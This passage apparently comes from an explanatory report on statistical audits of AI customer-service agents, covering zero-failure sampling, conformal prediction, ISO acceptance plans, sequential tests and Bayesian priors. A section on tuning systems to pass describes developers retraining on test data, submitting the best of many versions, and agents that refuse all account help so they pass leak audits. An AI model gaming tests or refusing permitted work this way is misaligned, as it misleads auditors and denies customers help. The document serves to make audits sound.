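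The remedy is to leave out one block for each quantity. The auditor needs 93 measurements for two quantities and 124 for three, and uses the largest measured value of each quantity as its limit. The auditor can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of the population meets all the limits at once, however the quantities are related.

Those numbers apply when the limits come from the data. If the standard fixes a limit for every quantity, 59 instances are enough, because the auditor can treat meeting all the limits as a single pass-or-fail result. For two quantities, the auditor can still keep a measured score by dividing each value by its limit and recording the larger ratio. If the largest of the 59 recorded ratios is below 1, all 59 instances have met both limits. The combined score doesn't give a separate tolerance limit for each quantity, which would require the additional 34 measurements.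 Zhang and colleagues note that the interpretation of Wilks's theorem in safety analysis is still disputed after more than two decades of use.

### Conformal prediction

The same argument about order underlies conformal prediction, a popular way to attach a guaranteed error rate to a machine-learning model's output. In its simplest form, a developer sets aside n examples with known answers, computes a score for each that is high when the model is badly wrong, and sorts the scores. The score of a new example of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order, so the chance that it is no higher than the largest of the n scores is at least n/(n + 1), the mean of the Beta(n, 1) distribution.

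For a 95% guarantee of this kind, 19 examples are enough, since 19/20 is 95%. A 95/95 tolerance limit needs 59. The conformal guarantee, which Hulsman calls marginal coverage, is an average over both the new example and all the sets of 19 examples that the developer might have drawn. Without ties, the chance of drawing a set whose maximum is at or above at least 95% of future scores is only 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. A tolerance limit requires that chance to be at least 95%.

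In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) gave the condition under which a conformal predictor also satisfies the two-part guarantee, and showed that this condition follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions. When the limit is the largest score, the condition reduces to 0.95^n ≤ 0.05, the auditor's formula for 59 clean inspections.

The two guarantees get closer as the calibration set grows. If a developer uses 1,000 examples and aims for 95% coverage on average, the true coverage will usually lie between about 93.6% and 96.3%, but it will still be below 95% about half the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same Beta distribution for this variation, again as a worst case when there are ties. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) extends the result to data that are not independent, but adds an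 error term.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* has a person check n answers, where n is 50 to 100, and divides the number correct by n + 1. Fifty correct answers out of 50 give a reliability level of 98.0%. From the same 50 checks, the zero-failure rule supports a claim of only 94.2% at 95% confidence. Both figures are correct. The 98.0% figure suits a developer who recalibrates often and cares about the long-run average, but an auditor who signs one certificate from one sample needs the 94.2% figure.

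## Acceptance, rejection and repeated testing

An auditor who decides from a sample may certify a population below the required rate, which is a false acceptance, or refuse one above it, which is a false rejection. The confidence level limits only the risk of false acceptance, so the 59-inspection rule does not protect an operator from false rejection when its agents meet the required rate but sometimes fail.

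### Why good operators often fail

A sampling plan's operating characteristic curve shows the probability of certifying a population at each true compliance rate, p. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, calls the curve the primary tool for studying a sampling plan. For a plan with 59 inspections and no failures allowed, the curve is p^59. The table compares this plan with two others that allow some failures and give the same 95% confidence.

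| True compliance rate | 59 inspections, no failures allowed | 93 inspections, one allowed | 153 inspections, three allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 97% | 17% | 23% | 32% |
| 98% | 30% | 44% | 63% |
| 99% | 55% | 76% | 93% |
| 99.5% | 74% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

Failing the audit is weak evidence that a population is below the required compliance rate. An operator with 1,000 failing agents out of 100,000 has a fifth of the failures that a 95/95 certificate allows, but still fails the 59-inspection audit 45% of the time. An operator who aims for 95% compliance and achieves 96% passes only 9% of the time. The operator must keep the number of failing agents below about 87, or 99.91% compliance, to have a 95% chance of passing.

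The plans with 93 and 153 inspections correspond to Wilks's second and fourth largest values. They are about as likely as the zero-failure plan to reject a population with 95% compliance, but much less likely to reject one with higher compliance. With 153 inspections, an operator with about 900 failing agents still passes 95% of the time.

### The case for allowing no failures

The zero-failure plan needs the smallest sample for a given claim, which matters when each inspection takes hours. It also rejects bad populations quickly. If 10% of agents fail, the auditor can expect the first failure at about the tenth inspection and can stop there.

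A zero-failure plan is also easier to present. Few auditors would want to sign a report saying that one sampled agent gave away a customer's address and that this was within the permitted number of failures. But the zero-failure plan supports the same 95/95 claim, so it allows just as many failures in the population.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* adds that when a test allows a failure, a reader of the result cannot tell whether the allowance reflects a deliberate trade-off between two kinds of error or makes room for bad test items. It favors allowing no failures and putting effort into checking the test set carefully, at least where tests are cheap and easy to repeat.

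One of its examples shows why the checking matters. In a set of 215 photographs of people aged 6 to 17, viewers judged one person to be almost 43, evidently because someone had recorded the wrong age. To pass with that photograph included, a shop relying on the viewers' estimates would have to ask everyone who looked under 43 for identification, rather than everyone who looked under 29. A plan that allowed one failure would have tolerated the clerical error.

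The number of failures in a larger sample also gives the operator some idea of how much work remains, whereas a sample of 59 with no failures gives only a lower bound on the compliance rate. If inspections are expensive and the operator has good reason to expect near-perfect compliance, the zero-failure plan is the sensible choice. Otherwise, the extra 34 or 94 inspections are probably worth the cost.

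### Acceptable quality limits

Industrial buyers and sellers usually negotiate over two points on the curve. The first is the acceptable quality limit, or AQL, a failure rate at which the producer's goods should normally pass. The second is a higher failure rate, at which the buyer wants to accept goods only rarely. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting goods at the first rate, and Dodge and Romig's consumer's risk is the chance of accepting them at the second. According to FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, written for international food inspection, common choices are 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's.

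Once the parties set both compliance rates and both risks, they can calculate the sample size and the number of failures to allow. Suppose the operator of the 100,000 agents wants a population with 99% compliance to pass at least 95% of the time, while the auditor requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of the agents comply. A plan with 181 inspections and up to four failures meets both requirements, and it passes the 99% population 96% of the time.

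An AQL of 1.5% does not on its own guarantee a buyer 98.5% compliance. One of the plans that FAO lists for this AQL is to test eight items and accept the lot only if none fail. A lot in which a quarter of the items are bad passes that plan 10% of the time.

These plans come from ISO 2859-1, whose third edition appeared in January 2026. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) describes its aim as putting economic and psychological pressure on the producer to keep the average quality at least as good as the AQL. The scheme also limits the risk that the buyer accepts an occasional poor lot. This approach makes sense for a supplier who delivers every week and loses money whenever a buyer refuses a lot, but it suits a single audit of a deployed population less well. According to Tomorrow's Food and Feed (2026), New Zealand raised a related objection to sampling plans based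 on ISO 2859-1 for a group of Asian food standards, saying that they were built around the producer's risk and might not protect consumers' health.

### Two ISO standards that start from zero failures

Some organisations refuse to use AQLs, and ISO 28594, *Combined accept-zero sampling systems and process control procedures for product acceptance* (2017), is written to fit that policy. It contains tables of plans that allow no failures, with rules for moving between normal, tightened and reduced inspection. The standard is meant to encourage suppliers to treat every failure as something to correct, which a contractual AQL was thought to discourage.

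Sampling is secondary in ISO 28594. Ideally, the customer accepts the product because the supplier can show that its process controls prevent faults. Inspectors sample to verify that those controls work, or as a stopgap while the supplier develops them. For the customer-service agents, the equivalent would be evidence that no agent can retrieve an address until the identity check has succeeded. The 59 inspections would then be used to test that evidence.

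ISO 28596, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), offers a compromise between the small zero-failure sample and the larger plans. The auditor draws a first sample, accepts if it contains no failures, and rejects if it contains many. If the number is in between, the auditor draws a second, larger sample and decides from the combined count. Very good and very bad populations usually need only the first sample. Auditors who already have reason to trust the population may start with a smaller sample. For a tolerable failure rate of 5% and a nominal confidence of 70%, the first sample is 36 items with low trust and 24 with high trust.

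In one worked example, an auditor checks a steel retailer's valuations of its raw materials. The tolerable error rate is 5% and the nominal confidence level is 90%. The first sample of 52 contains four errors, which is too many to accept but fewer than the seven that would mean rejection. The second sample of 185 contains seven more. The total of eleven is the most the plan allows, so the auditor accepts the valuations.

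A population with exactly 5% errors would pass this plan about 49% of the time, and one with 7% errors about 11% of the time. The 90% in this example is therefore not a confidence level in the sense used for a zero-failure certificate. ISO acknowledges that the stated limits on both kinds of decision error do not hold in a small interval around the tolerable rate. The plan is a reasonable way to sort good populations from bad ones, but an auditor could not use it to certify "at least 95%" at 90% confidence.

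(The statistical names for the two errors are no help in comparing standards. NIST calls the rejection of a good lot a type I error, while ISO 28596 gives that name to the acceptance of a bad one.)

### Trying again after a refusal

Because the 59-inspection rule rejects so many good populations, honest operators will often ask for another audit. An operator at 99% compliance passes at least one of three audits 91% of the time. But repeated audits also help bad operators. A population at exactly 95% compliance fails any one audit with probability 0.9515 and ten in a row with probability 0.9515^10, or 61%, so it passes at least one of the ten with probability 39%. If the operator shows a customer only the audit it passed, the customer cannot tell that the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

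Even within a single audit, an auditor who restarts the count after every failure and waits for 59 clean inspections in a row will eventually get them from almost any population. At 95% compliance this takes about 390 inspections on average.

Extending the sample is a subtler mistake. Suppose the auditor plans 59 inspections, finds one failure, and decides to continue to 93 because the larger plan allows one. Either plan is valid if the auditor chooses it in advance. Switching between them gives a 95% population two ways to pass:

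0.95^59 + 59 × 0.05 × 0.95^58 × 0.95^34 = 0.0485 + 0.0263 = 0.075

The chance of a false acceptance is then 7.5%, not 5%.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the attempts before the first one begins. The auditor allows a 2.5% chance of false acceptance at the first attempt, 1.25% at the second, 0.625% at the third, and so on, halving each time. However many attempts there are, these allowances never add up to more than 5%. The usual formula gives the sample sizes:

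| Attempt | Allowed chance of false acceptance | Clean inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 72 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 86 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 99 |
| 4 | 0.3125% | 113 |

Each further attempt requires 13 or 14 more inspections than the last. This works only if everyone knows from the start that there may be more attempts. An auditor who begins with 59 inspections has used almost the whole 5%, leaving too little for a second attempt. The count must also include attempts by other auditors, since an operator could otherwise hire a new firm after each refusal and start again at 72.

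For an operator with 99% compliance, three attempts on this schedule give an 81% chance of a certificate and can take up to 257 inspections, although each attempt can stop at its first failure. The single plan with 153 inspections and three allowed failures gives the same operator a 93% chance. If the agents have not changed between audits, one larger sample at the start is usually better than a series of small ones.

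An operator that passes its own test can still fail the auditor's. FAO notes that if a producer and a buyer apply the same plan in turn, the chance that goods pass the first inspection and fail the second can be as high as 25%, when the chance of passing each is one half. An operator at 99% compliance is very close to this worst case under the 59-inspection rule. FAO suggests that the producer use a stricter plan than the buyer's or aim for better quality.

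### Repairing only the failures found

After a refusal, an operator will usually repair the agents that failed. Suppose 6,000 of the 100,000 agents leak data and the audit catches four of them. After the repair, 5,996 still leak. The chance that a fresh random sample of 59 contains no leaking agents is 2.6% both before and after the repair. If the auditor retested the same 59 agents, they would all pass, but the result would provide no evidence about the other 99,941.

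The repair matters only if it reaches agents that nobody inspected. If all four leaks came from one faulty instruction in a configuration template, correcting the template everywhere might remove thousands of failures. Because that changes the population, the auditor then needs a new random sample, with the smaller error allowance of a second attempt.

Under the industrial standard ISO 28596, a supplier may resubmit a rejected lot only if the purchaser is satisfied that all the nonconforming items have been removed or replaced, and only if all interested parties agree. In the procedure NIST describes, inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace all the bad ones.

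That procedure gives a different kind of guarantee, about average quality after inspection over many lots. If a share f of each lot fails and the plan passes such lots with probability P, the average failure rate after inspection is about P × f, because rejected lots are fully inspected and leave with no failures. For the 59-inspection rule this is (1 − f)^59 × f. It is small when f is small, because there are few failures to find, and when f is large, because nearly every lot gets full inspection. The maximum is about 0.6%, when one item in 60 fails. But at that failure rate 63% of lots need full inspection, which isn't feasible for 100,000 agents at several hours each.

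### Audits that can stop at any time

Dividing the 5% among attempts still requires the auditor to fix each sample size in advance. Other tests let the auditor look at the results after every inspection and stop whenever they are good enough. The simplest comes from a sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, and statisticians now often explain it as a series of bets.

Suppose the auditor starts with £1 and bets, before each inspection, that more than 95% of the population complies. The auditor guesses that the true compliance rate is 99%, so a pass multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 95%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is below 95%, the auditor loses money on average.

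In a game that is fair or worse, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds whenever the auditor chooses to stop. The auditor can therefore certify 95/95 as soon as the total reaches £20, and can keep testing after a failure without having to justify it.

With these odds, the auditor reaches £20 after 73 inspections if there are no failures, 113 if there is one and 153 if there are two. The fixed plans need 59, 93 and 124, so being able to stop at any time requires roughly a quarter more inspections. An operator with 99% compliance eventually passes, after about 120 inspections on average. At 97%, the money tends to shrink, and the auditor will usually run out of budget without certifying.

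The zero-failure rule is the riskiest version of this betting game. The auditor stakes all the money on each agent complying, so each pass multiplies it by 1/0.95 and the first failure loses all of it. After 59 passes, £1 becomes £20.62.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use bets of this kind for audits in which the tester also chooses each test case based on earlier results. Practitioners often work this way, with only 10 to 50 cases. Because they look for failures, their results cannot show how the system performs on average. Zhou and colleagues therefore test for a "failure mode", meaning a sizeable group of inputs (at least 5% of the total in their experiments) on which the average score is below a required threshold.

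The audit tests two opposed hypotheses. The first is that no failure mode exists, and the auditor bets against it by picking groups that look weak. The second is that the auditor's search strategy will find a failure mode within a set budget. The system fails if the evidence refutes the first hypothesis, and passes this particular audit if the evidence refutes the second. Zhou and colleagues prove that no such test can meaningfully refute the second hypothesis before the budget is used up, because a search that has found nothing so far might still succeed.

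One experiment applied the method to software that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time in individual categories. An automated auditor that learned from each result focused on the weak categories without being told which they were. In simulations with a planted weakness in chemistry questions, an auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 observations to expose it.

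In those simulations, the flawed systems often passed audits that used less capable search strategies. Zhou and colleagues regard these results as mathematically correct, because the systems did pass those audits, but warn that readers could mistake them for proof of robustness. Passing shows that a system is sound everywhere only if the search strategy is certain to find a weakness eventually if one exists.

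An adaptive search is probably the better way to discover which kinds of customer-service agent leak data, but it cannot replace the random sample. An auditor who wants to certify that a given share of the 100,000 agents comply may choose when to stop sampling, but must still pick the agents at random.

### Tuning a system to pass

A developer who knows the test can adjust the system until it passes. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* notes that the literature on zero-failure tests more or less assumes this, since engineers calibrate a product before they submit it. The proposed test for age-estimation software goes further. The tester runs the software on photographs of people aged 12 to 17, then sets the threshold just above the highest estimated age. The software therefore passes by construction, and its score is the share of adults it can still approve without a manual check.

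According to the paper, choosing the threshold after the test may make the software look more reliable than a threshold fixed in advance would, but this worry seems overstated for a single threshold. The highest of 59 randomly sampled estimates is one of Wilks's tolerance limits, so it still supports a 95/95 claim about minors. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer retrains the software on the test photographs. It also fails if the developer tries ten versions and submits the one that does best, because each version is another chance to pass.

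Requiring a second score, the share of adults cleared, shows how many adults a model fails to clear in order to pass. One comparison covered two algorithms, with three trained models of each. After a test with 60 photographs of minors, the OR-CNN models cleared 51% to 59% of adults and the CORAL-CNN models cleared 40% to 47%. With 1,550 photographs the order reversed, so a shop that relied on the smaller test would have chosen the wrong software. CORAL-CNN still cleared 25% to 35% of adults, but OR-CNN cleared only 5% to 21%, because it had badly misjudged a few teenagers, which raised its thresholds.

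The operator of the customer-service agents could tune them in the same way. An agent that refuses to discuss accounts with anyone will never disclose data to an unverified caller, and 100,000 such agents would pass every audit in this section. The auditor should therefore also record how often the sampled agents help customers who have proved their identity. It also makes sense for the operator to freeze the configuration before the auditor draws the sample, so that nobody can adjust the agents to the test once it has begun.

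## What the stated confidence means

If the auditor fixes the plan in advance and allows no retries, "95% confidence" means that a population below the required compliance rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. A customer may misread it as a 95% chance that a certified operator's agents meet the required rate, but that chance also depends on which operators apply.

### How many certificates are wrong

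Suppose 1,000 operators apply for a 95/95 certificate. Each has either a good population, in which 99.9% of agents comply, or a bad one, in which 94% do. The probability of passing 59 inspections is 0.999^59, or 94%, for a good population and 0.94^59, or 2.6%, for a bad one.

For the same audit at the same confidence level, the share of certificates that are wrong depends on how many populations are bad. If 500 of 1,000 populations are bad, the auditor certifies about 471 good ones and 13 bad ones, so about 3% of the certificates are wrong. If 950 are bad, the auditor certifies about 47 good ones and 25 bad ones, so about a third are wrong.

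| Bad populations among 1,000 applicants | Good ones certified | Bad ones certified | Share of certificates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 848 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 471 | 13 | 2.7% |
| 950 | 47 | 25 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 26 | 100% |

In the last row every certificate is wrong, yet the auditor has kept the promise, because fewer than 5% of the bad populations passed.

A good population is about 36 times as likely as a bad one to produce a clean sample of 59, so such a sample multiplies the odds that the population is good by about 36. Even odds become about 36 to 1, and odds of 19 to 1 against become about 2 to 1 in favour. When 950 of every 1,000 applicants are bad, as in the second case, the auditor would need 97 clean inspections per applicant to keep wrong certificates below 5% of those issued.

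Auditors can get a rough idea of their applicants from their own pass rate. In this example 48% of applicants pass when half are bad, and 7% pass when 95% are bad. A firm that turns nearly everyone away looks strict, but its few certificates may deserve less trust than those of a firm that passes half. (A low pass rate does not prove that the applicants are bad, since the 59-inspection rule also refuses most populations at 97% or 98%.)

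### Starting from a prior belief

The confidence stated in a zero-failure certificate is frequentist, meaning that it describes how often the procedure errs over many uses. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, explains that statisticians say "confidence" rather than "probability" because, once the data are in, the calculated range either contains the true rate or does not.

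A Bayesian auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the compliance rate before any inspection, and updates it with the results. In the example of the 1,000 operators, the mix of good and bad applicants served as the prior. An auditor who is assessing one operator and has no record of such a mix must get a prior from somewhere else.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, under which every compliance rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n clean inspections, each rate p receives a weight proportional to p^n, the chance that it would produce a clean sample. The probability that the true rate is below 95% is then

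∫₀^0.95 pⁿ dp / ∫₀^1 pⁿ dp = 0.95^(n+1)

This is the frequentist formula with n + 1 in place of n, so it requires 58 clean inspections instead of 59. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports the same difference of one between the two methods for self-driving cars, where it is one mile in hundreds of millions.

The near-agreement depends on the uniform prior, so it doesn't show that the customer's reading was right. A uniform prior is a strange assumption for a working product, because it implies that, before the audit, there is a 50% chance that more than half of the agents fail and only a 5% chance that the population meets a required rate of 95%.

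A uniform prior on the compliance rate p is also not a neutral way to express ignorance. The chance that two randomly chosen agents both comply is p², and an auditor who considers every value of p² equally likely does not consider every value of p equally likely. That auditor would need 57 clean inspections for a 95/95 claim. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with little information, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. Zhao and colleagues mention that regulatory guidance suggests it. It requires only 38 clean inspections for the same claim, 20 fewer than the uniform prior on p.

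When a sample has no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to the choice of prior, as Zhao and colleagues warn, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can add unjustified assumptions. The choice would hardly matter if the data contained many failures.

### The worst prior an assessor will defend

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief that he or she can defend, such as "I am 50% sure that at least 99.9% of these agents comply", instead of a complete prior. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. Bishop and colleagues published work of this kind in 2011, and researchers including Littlewood, Strigini, Salako and Zhao have since extended it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies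 the method to tests that are not independent.

When every test is clean, the worst prior has only two points. Suppose the assessor is sure to degree θ that at least 99.9% of agents comply. The worst prior puts all of that belief at exactly 99.9%, the rate within the belief at which a clean sample is least likely. The remaining 1 − θ goes just below 95%, where the certificate is false but a failure is hardest to find. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the population meets the required rate after n clean inspections is then

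θ × 0.999^n / (θ × 0.999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.95^n)

For this probability to reach 95%, the auditor needs the following samples:

| Prior confidence that at least 99.9% comply (θ) | Clean inspections needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 15 |
| 50% | 59 |
| 10% | 103 |

The operator will argue for the top row, so the auditor should ask where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues would base it on how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be sound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a formula for such a record in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the assessor started with a uniform prior, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore justify 90%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new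 product may not resemble the old ones. Few operators of AI agents have eight comparable deployments with measured compliance.

Under this method, an assessor whose only stated belief concerns a compliance rate of 99.9% can never certify 99.95%, however many clean inspections follow, because the worst prior consistent with that belief allows the rate to be exactly 99.9%. An assessor who will not defend any prior belief cannot certify anything this way, whereas the frequentist rule still works with 59 clean inspections.

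The worst prior also depends on the claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) study the probability that software will handle its next m uses without failing. The worst prior for that claim differs from the one for a limit on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a prior that is cautious for one claim to assess another makes the result too optimistic.

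### Which reading to put on a certificate

Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a single probability for the event people care about, such as a failure during the next flight. They call the classical interpretation "rather contrived" because it refers to experiments nobody has carried out. A Bayesian can also use evidence from outside the test, including the quality of the design and the results of earlier checks.

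The frequentist guarantee does not depend on anyone's prior beliefs about the compliance rate. An operator who expects every agent to comply and a customer who expects many failures can both verify that the procedure certifies a deficient population at most 5% of the time. This matters when the operator pays the auditor, because an auditor who had to choose a prior could easily be paid to choose a favourable one.

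The frequentist claim seems safer to print on a certificate that strangers will read. A customer deciding whether to rely on the certificate still needs some idea of how many deficient operators apply for certification, and so has to do at least a rough Bayesian calculation. Conservative Bayesian inference is most useful when the parties can agree on a modest prior belief before testing starts.

### Where sampling runs out

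Under the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is at most one in a billion takes three billion tests with no failures. In a population of 100,000 agents, the smallest possible failing share above zero is one in 100,000, so requirements this strict concern other rates, such as failures per flight hour, mile or conversation.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the software runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. A tester would wait on average 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Certifying the rate with the zero-failure rule would take three times as long.

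A requirement of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also show that if software has run for some number of hours without a failure, an observer with no other information should give it only a 50% chance of running that long again without one.

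AI agents are easier to copy than flight computers, and testers can often run them faster than real time. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system that has to meet their ten-hour requirement receives only one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a first failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. But the tester must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If each of the 100,000 customer-service agents handles 100 conversations a week, together they will complete three billion in less than six years, and someone would have to judge every one without missing a leak.

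Repairing faults during testing helps less than one might hope, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and found that discovering the last fault that needed repair would alone take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

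A strong prior does not solve the problem either. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

Some regulators have therefore tried not to depend on such claims. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can support that figure with about 30,000 demands without a failure, and a separate safety mechanism has to provide the rest of the protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding class of software, even though it recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate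 ultra-high reliability.

Kalra and Paddock drew public attention to the problem using the example of self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's fleet drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without any would be enough to certify those rates.

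Waymo passed one million miles with nobody behind the wheel in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). A million miles without a death would still be compatible with a death rate 275 times that of human drivers.

Zhao and colleagues recalculated the figure of 275 million miles with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

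The conservative Bayesian method no longer reduces the miles required once the record includes deaths. For a target 20% better than human drivers and a record of 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the frequentist method requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative Bayesian method, with the same 90% belief, requires 79 billion. The worst prior in that case puts 90% of its probability on the lowest death rate that the assessor considers physically possible, where 43 deaths would be extremely unlikely, and the other 10% just above the target, where they would be unsurprising. Zhao and colleagues defend the larger figure as in the interest of public safety. The figure probably reflects the crudeness of a two-point prior more than anything about cars, and an assessor who could justify a more detailed prior in advance would need fewer miles.

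### Proving part of the system safe

Testers need fewer samples if a proof can rule out failures in most situations. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, September 2026) combines proof with sampling. Suppose a proof covers all inputs except a share w of those that occur in real use. The overall failure rate is then w times the failure rate within the unproven part. To certify that the overall rate is below a limit τ, the tester needs about 3w/τ runs without a failure, all drawn from the unproven part.

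For a limit of one in a billion, a proof that covers all but a thousandth of real use reduces the runs needed from three billion to three million. A proof that covers all but a millionth reduces them to 3,000. If the unproven share is no larger than the limit, no sampling is needed.

Ray and Thakkar illustrate the idea with a small safety monitor whose inputs are mostly small numbers. An automatic solver proves that no input below 50 can cause a failure, and these inputs make up 99.4% of real use. Inputs of 50 or more may trigger a condition too difficult for the solver, so the tester samples only those, and each run provides as much evidence as about 175 runs on ordinary inputs.

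The figures for one in a billion come from a calculation, not an experiment, and the calculation assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs. Ray and Thakkar's tool is also limited to fairly simple integer programs. They could evaluate 126 of the 601 programs in a public benchmark collection, and the tool produced an exact failure rate for 59 of those.

An auditor may be able to prove something about the ordinary code around a large language model, though nobody can prove in this way what the model will output. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 customer-service agents can only look up the status of an order, and the permission system prevents them from retrieving personal data. Every failure must then be among the other 40,000. If the population had more than 5,000 failures, too many for a 95% certificate, more than 12.5% of that group would be failures. The auditor therefore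 needs only 23 clean inspections in that group, compared with 59 in the whole population. For a required compliance rate of 99%, the number falls from 299 to 119.

Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof can contain mistakes and that it applies to a formal description of the system, which may differ from the system itself. If the live agents' permissions differ from those the auditor checked, the 23 inspections offer no protection against leaks among the 60,000. The auditor could inspect some of those agents anyway or, like Zhao and colleagues, treat verification as a reason for a strong prior belief rather than certainty.

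### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling is another way to learn about rare failures. The tester runs risky cases more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for this by weighting each result. The weight is the frequency of that kind of case in real use divided by its frequency in the test.

Suppose callers who claim to be the account holder's spouse make up one conversation in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about one such call. The tester instead runs 1,000 test conversations, half of them spouse calls, and ten of the spouse calls lead to a leak. Each spouse call has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated leak rate is 10 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 50,000. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need about 50,000 conversations to see one leak.

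DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a way to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate of robots, drones and vehicles. The tester first fits a statistical model to simulated tests to estimate where conditions become unsafe. The tester then draws extra cases from the conditions that look dangerous, reweights the results and calculates the limit. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a drone holding its height, this method gave tighter limits than ordinary random testing.

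DNV reserves some tests for ordinary cases because the model may be wrong about where the danger is. The weights can give such a mistake a large effect on the estimate. In the spouse-call example, an ordinary conversation has a weight of almost 2, so one leak there would raise the estimate as much as 999 leaks in spouse calls. Ray and Thakkar note that many methods for rare events produce only an estimate, or a range that is accurate only for large samples. A guarantee requires giving every kind of input some minimum chance of selection and using a limit that is valid for the sample size used.

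Importance sampling does not reduce the number of tests needed to show a low failure rate when no failures are found. If none of the 1,000 test conversations had led to a leak, only 500 of them would have covered the other 99.9% of real traffic, and by the rule of three the failure rate there could still be as high as 0.6%. A plain random sample of 1,000 would have given a limit of 0.3%. Importance sampling is better suited to estimating the rate of a failure that the tester already knows how to provoke.

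DNV also makes its guarantee conditional on a realistic simulator and correct assumptions about normal operation. The estimate for the customer-service agents depends on how often spouse calls occur. If these calls make up one conversation in 100 instead of the assumed one in 1,000, the true leak rate is ten times the estimate.

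## What counts as an instance and as a failure

The samples described so far consist of instances, conversations, miles or flight hours. The arithmetic is the same for each, but a certificate covers only the kind of unit that the auditor drew at random.

### One instance or fifty-nine

Suppose the auditor holds 59 conversations with a single customer-service agent and sees no leak. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that this agent leaks in at most 5% of such conversations, but learns nothing about the other 99,999 agents. If the auditor instead holds one conversation with each of 59 randomly chosen agents and sees no leak, the same 5% bound applies to the average leak rate across the population, but not to the share of agents that fail.

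AI researchers usually sample in the first way. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a language model before and after fine-tuning (additional training on selected examples). Two thousand runs of each version typically produce no failure, so by the rule of three each version fails in at most about 0.15% of runs. Because this limit is the same for both versions, it cannot show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer.

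Even for a single model, the failure rate depends on how the tester looks for failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the method of provoking harm, the scoring rule, the threat considered and the sampling method. Counting borderline replies as harmful, for example, raises the rate without any change in the model. A certificate should therefore state what the auditor sampled, how each inspection worked and what counted as a failure.

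### When an inspection can miss a failure

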